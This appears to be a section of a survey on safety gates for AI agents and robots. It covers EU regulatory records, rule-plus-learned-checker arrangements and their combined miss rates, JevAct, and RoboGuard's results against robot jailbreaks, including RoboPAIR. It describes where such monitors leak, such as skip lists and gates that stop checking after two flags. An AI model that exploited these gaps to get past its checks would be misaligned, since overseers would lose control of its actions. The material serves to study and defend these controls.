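Of the 43 cases of interpretation, 24 concerned whether one "yes" from a customer covers several announced changes or only the next one. If it covers them all, the airline agent's violation rate without a gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, while the rate with the gate stays at 2.6%. Adding two rules to cover the three missed violations raised the shop's measured violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. The rate rose because the first set of rules had missed half of the violations, not because the agent's behavior had changed.

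### What EU law requires

The EU Machinery Regulation, which covers machines such as industrial robots, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Some documents still give the original date of 14 January, which was later corrected (IBF Solutions). The text published by the Council of the EU (2023) requires several records.

| What the machine must record | Which machines | For how long |
|---|---|---|
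| Evidence of changes to its software or configuration | All covered machines, where relevant | Not specified |
| Versions of safety software installed after sale, and data on interventions | All covered machines, where relevant | Five years after installation |
| Data on the decisions of software that performs a safety function | Machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

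The version log would help an auditor find out which filter was running when an accident happened. But the regulation doesn't specify what the decision data must contain, or require that anyone be able to rerun a decision. The version log and the decision data serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. These provisions don't give an injured worker a right to see the log or the data.

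The regulation also prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules, including changes made while it learns, if they could create a hazard. A filter that adjusts its own threshold during operation would therefore require evidence that no adjustment could create a hazard.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that stopped learning before it was sold, as most of the learned robot filters described earlier would have. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from training. Intertek is a testing company, so a broad reading would bring it business. This matters because safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning need an outside assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*.

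Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article doesn't require decisions to be reproducible. The high-risk category includes certain uses in recruitment and credit scoring, but an agent that only tidies a shared drive would probably fall outside it.

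This requirement does not apply yet. An amending law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Under the same law, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, 2026). Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) explains that these requirements must reflect the AI Act's main obligations. Until the requirements exist, manufacturers may use standards developed for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation itself.

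### Safety standards for driving

Two voluntary standards deal with the safety of automated driving more directly. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by inadequate design or performance rather than by a malfunction. For example, a car might misjudge whether a school bus's lights are flashing even though its cameras and computer work as designed. Developers who follow the standard have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and test how the car handles them.

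UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. It doesn't specify whether a constraint should be written or learned. For a written rule, the evidence could include a proof, but the developer would also have to justify the proof's assumptions, such as how hard the car ahead can brake. For a learned filter, the developer would rely more on test results and on monitoring after deployment.

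## How can written and learned constraints be combined?

Many of the filters described so far combine written and learned constraints. AEGIS, for example, applies a hand-written distance rule to an obstacle that a vision-language model selects. Five arrangements are common, and they differ in what the written and learned parts each decide.

| Arrangement | What the written part decides | What the learned part decides | Example |
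|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Whether to block an action | Whether to block an action | A deletion runs only if the folder rule and the checker both allow it |
| Skip list | Which actions run without a learned check | Whether the other actions run | Deletions in `test-output` run at once, and the checker reviews the rest |
| Learned facts | Whether the facts permit the action | What the facts are | A model works out who owns a file, and code blocks the deletion of colleagues' files |
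| Model-drafted rules | Whether each action runs | What the rules say, before the agent starts work | A model turns the company's file policy into code, which then stays fixed |
| Simplex architecture | What a verified backup does, and usually when it takes over | What to do the rest of the time | A learned policy drives the cart until the brakes would only just stop it in time |

One product can combine written and learned constraints in several ways. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user's deny rules can block a call even if the checker would allow it, and a skip list exempts project edits from the checker.

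### How the error rates combine

Suppose a written rule misses 30% of forbidden actions and a learned checker misses 20%. If both must approve an action, a forbidden one runs only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of the time. But if the rule also misses everything the checker misses, the joint miss rate is 20%, the same as with the checker alone. The rate could also be zero, as in the office example, where the folder rule and the checker had no errors in common.

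False blocks add up because either the written mask or the learned model can stop an action. If their false-block rates are 2% and 3% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 5%.

Two parts that rely on the same false fact tend to fail together, while parts that use different evidence may fail almost independently. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, 110 of the 1,053 commands got past both auto mode and the human testers, compared with about 100 expected if their errors were independent.

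A skip list can increase the share of dangerous actions that run. If 10% of dangerous actions are on the list and the checker misses 20% of the rest, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% will run. Even with a perfect checker, the 10% on the list would still run. Halving the checker's miss rate would lower the total to 19%, hardly better than the 20% from keeping the original checker and deleting the list.

How a rule and a learned checker are connected matters as much as how good each one is. Suppose the rule misses 30% of unsafe actions, the checker misses 20%, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 6% if both must approve an action, but 44% (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) if either approval is enough. A developer can accidentally create the second arrangement by running the rule first, treating its approval as final, and sending only the actions it refuses to the checker.

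*AgentTrust* avoids part of this problem. Its 170 written rules run first, and an optional language-model judge reviews only the calls that the rules leave unclear. The system applies the stricter verdict, so the judge can't overturn a rule's warning. If the judge is unreachable, the call goes to further review. But the judge never sees calls that the rules clearly allow, so it can't catch a harmful call that the rules allow by mistake. The published accuracy of 95% is for the rules without the judge, so it doesn't show how much the judge adds.

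None of these arrangements supplies information that both the written and learned constraints lack. Stating exactly what the user had authorised supplied the missing information and reduced both the permission checkers' misses and their false blocks.

### Code checks and fixed-choice questions

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate for tool calls that combines rules drafted by a model, facts estimated by a learned model, and two components that can each object to a call. Claude Opus 4.6 turns a written policy into Python code, a list of yes-or-no questions, and a rule for combining the answers. When an agent proposes a change to the database, the code checks facts in the tool records, such as how long ago a customer booked a flight. The model Kev-27B answers questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel. Kev returns a probability for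 each fixed answer rather than text, and JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.

JevAct flags the call if the code finds a violation or the answers don't satisfy the rule. The agent then receives the reasons and can revise its proposal.

The researchers removed each part in turn, using GPT-4.1 as the agent on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench.

| Gate | Tasks completed | Flags per task |
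|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – |
| Code checks only | 68.0% | 0.28 |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% | 0.29 |
| Both | 72.0% | 0.38 |
| Every change flagged once, without a check | 50.0% | 1.00 |

The code alone produced 18 of the 22 points of improvement. Adding Kev gained the other four, but that is a difference of two tasks in a single run and could easily be chance. The full gate raised 0.38 flags per task, compared with about 0.57 expected if the code and Kev never flagged the same call. This suggests that they often flag the same calls, although the agent's behaviour also differed between runs.

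A flag gives the agent a second try, which might help even if the flag carries no information. To test this, the researchers used a different simulated customer and ran each task three times. GPT-4.1 completed 26% of tasks in all three runs without a gate, 28% when it had to reconsider every change, and 40% with JevAct. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, reconsidering every change raised the figure from 32% to 42%, and so did random flags. The full gate did no better, so there is no sign that its verdicts helped that agent.

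The results also depend on the test. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, JevAct improved all eight agents, and the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Most of these agents had been giving up too early, which JevAct checks for separately. The gain disappeared when the researchers changed the simulated customer.

On 260 labelled airline calls, Kev caught only 32 of the 101 wrong ones and flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones. No threshold would have caught all the wrong calls, because 42 of them failed none of the compiled questions. The questions covered the airline's policy, but these calls were wrong for the particular customer.

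The drafted code also needed correction. On held-out tasks, the first version flagged 11.3% of correct changes. That rate fell to 1.4% after Opus reviewed examples of the flags and fixed the mistakes it found. Because real violations are assumed to be rare, the compiler also drops any question for which Kev confidently reports a violation on more than 10% of a tool's recorded calls. But 101 of the 260 labelled calls were wrong, so this filter may have dropped some questions that detected real errors.

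### RoboGuard

A robot that plans with a language model is vulnerable to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to bypass the model's safety training. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks such a robot's plans before they run. People write general rules, such as not harming anyone. A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, uses a map of what the robot has detected to translate these rules into temporal-logic constraints on specific actions, such as `goto(region_1)`. Ordinary code then tests the plan against the constraints and substitutes a safe plan if the original breaks any.

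RoboGuard's constraints change as the robot's map changes. In one trial, an attacker told a real robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore while the map contained no people. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard generated a constraint that stopped the robot from driving towards that person.

The main experiment used 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environment, for 210 trials per attack.

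| Attack | Unsafe plans run, no RoboGuard | Unsafe plans run, RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request placed in a jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreak written by RoboPAIR, an attack program | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not tested | 5.2% |

The robot completed every safe task with and without RoboGuard. On a real wheeled robot, 35 RoboPAIR attacks all succeeded without RoboGuard and all failed with it. With so few trials, the true attack success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%. Both language models were GPT-4o, so the exact rates are out of date.

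Ravichandran and colleagues weakened the learned part by having the model write constraints without first reasoning step by step. Attacks in the office-building environments then succeeded 12.8% of the time, up from 4.3%. They didn't test the language model as a judge without the logic, so the experiment doesn't measure what the logic contributes.

The code provably returns a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the robot's planner proposed. The remaining failures therefore came from wrong or missing constraints. In some trials, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

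### Learned controllers with a verified backup

The *Simplex architecture* lets an unverified controller, such as a neural network, run a machine as long as a monitor predicts that a verified backup could still keep it safe. Developers then need to verify only the backup and the monitor. In the cart example, the backup brakes at every step. At speed three with five free cells, the monitor must hand control to the backup at once, because waiting one more step would leave too little room to stop.

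The monitor has to predict what the machine will do, and a written model may not be available. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn the predictions from experience with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that attaches an estimate of uncertainty to each prediction. Before each step, the monitor predicts what would happen if the learned policy took its action and the backup then took over for a fixed number of steps. Each predicted state is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. The learned policy's action runs only if every ellipsoid is within the safety limits and the last one is inside a region that the backup provably never leaves.

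With this shield, the agent had no safety violations on any of ten simulated tasks at the end of training. The policy was still unsafe when the researchers ran it without the shield. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to produce reliable uncertainty estimates.

Safety also reduced reward. On one obstacle course, the shielded agent averaged 22.9, while an agent that learned safety through penalties averaged 34.2 but had a measured safety probability of zero.

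Goodall and Belardinelli didn't report results for the backup alone, but one task came close to testing it. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot stayed upright and scored 1,000, which equals the bonus for not falling over during the 1,000 steps, so it presumably stood still. The backup's verified region was too small for the learned policy to do anything useful. The guarantee was also fairly weak there, because a permitted risk of 0.01% per step adds up to as much as 10% over the episode.

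### A wrapper that guarantees arrival

A backup can also guarantee that a machine eventually reaches its goal. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a fallback controller that provably reaches a goal region and stays there with a trained policy that usually earns more reward but might never get there. Its CALF-Wrapper chooses between them using the trained policy's critic, which estimates future reward.

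The wrapper records the critic's value at the start. When the current value exceeds the recorded one by at least a fixed amount, the trained policy may act, and the wrapper updates the record to the current value. The wrapper also lets the trained policy act at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. The fallback acts at all remaining steps, and at every step once the machine is in the goal region.

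The proof doesn't require the critic to be accurate. For example, if the first value is −5, the wrapper caps all values at 0, and each increase must be at least 0.05, the record can rise at most 100 times. The random turns also run out eventually. After that, only the fallback acts, so the machine reaches the goal.

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper against each of its parts alone. The table gives the average reward and the share of 100 trials that ended in the goal region. The results are for well-trained policies and a setting that limits the random turns. Rewards closer to zero are better.

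| Task | Trained policy alone | Fallback alone | CALF-Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | −341, 77% | −373, 100% | −203, 100% |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | −625, 92% | −763, 100% | −481, 100% |
| Steer an underwater vehicle | −539, 100% | −660, 100% | −498, 100% |

Combining the trained policy with the fallback got more reward than using either alone on all three tasks, although its lead over the trained policy on the cart task could be due to chance. When the policy was poorly trained, the combination still got the underwater vehicle to the goal every time, but its average reward was −1,889, far below the −660 of the fallback alone.

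The guarantee also includes no deadline for reaching the goal. In the setting that gave the poorly trained policy the most turns, the vehicle reached the goal before time ran out in only 10% of trials.

The proof doesn't depend on how accurate the critic is, and the researchers tested this by adding random noise to the critic's values. Even when the noise was 200 times the required increase, the machine reached the goal in every trial, though the underwater vehicle's reward fell almost to the level of the fallback alone. The guarantee doesn't cover collisions or other violations on the way to the goal.

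### Which guarantees survive

When both the written rules and the learned checker must approve an action, the checker can block more actions but can't override the rules, so a written ban on payments over £500 holds however bad the checker is. A statistical limit on the checker's misses also holds, because the combined system can miss only what the checker misses. This assumes that the rules' refusals don't lead the agent to propose more actions of the kind the checker tends to miss. If a skip list lets some actions bypass the checker, the limit covers only the actions that reach it.

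Adding a learned checker to a written shield may remove the guarantee that a safe action is always available. At speed three with five free cells, the cart's shield permits only braking. If the learned checker blocks braking, the cart has no permitted action. In a physical system, the checker should not be able to block the backup action.

JevAct has no hard prohibitions, even for violations its code can detect with certainty. After two flags, it runs the agent's next proposal unchecked, and if the code crashes, it counts the result as no violation. These choices keep the agent from getting stuck, which suits a benchmark that measures completed tasks. A cap on payments would have to keep refusing a payment over the limit, however often the agent tries.

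A proof that assumes a learned model's output is correct doesn't cover cases where that output is wrong. If the model wrongly allows 3% of forbidden actions, those actions run even if the code that reads its output is proven correct. RoboGuard's theorem likewise depends on the constraints its language model writes and on an accurate map.

The theorem for the recovery-based shield assumes that the Gaussian process estimates its uncertainty correctly and that the predicted states follow a nearly normal distribution. On the obstacle courses, the researchers' statistical tests rejected the second assumption at every predicted step from the 12th to the 20th, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply there. The error may be harmless, because tests with 5,000 samples can detect small departures from normality and the shield had no violations on those courses at the end of training.

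Developers can sometimes make a proof depend less on the learned part. CALF-Wrapper relies only on an upper limit on the critic's values, which ordinary code can enforce. For the office agent, the code could treat a file as a colleague's whenever the model is unsure who owns it. This would prevent deletions when the model is unsure, but the agent could still delete a colleague's file if the model is confident and wrong about the owner.

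When a model drafts the rules, a prohibition is sure to stay in force only if the model can't remove it while the agent is working. Developers can prevent removal by freezing the rules before deployment or, as in Progent, by requiring approval for any change that would permit new calls.
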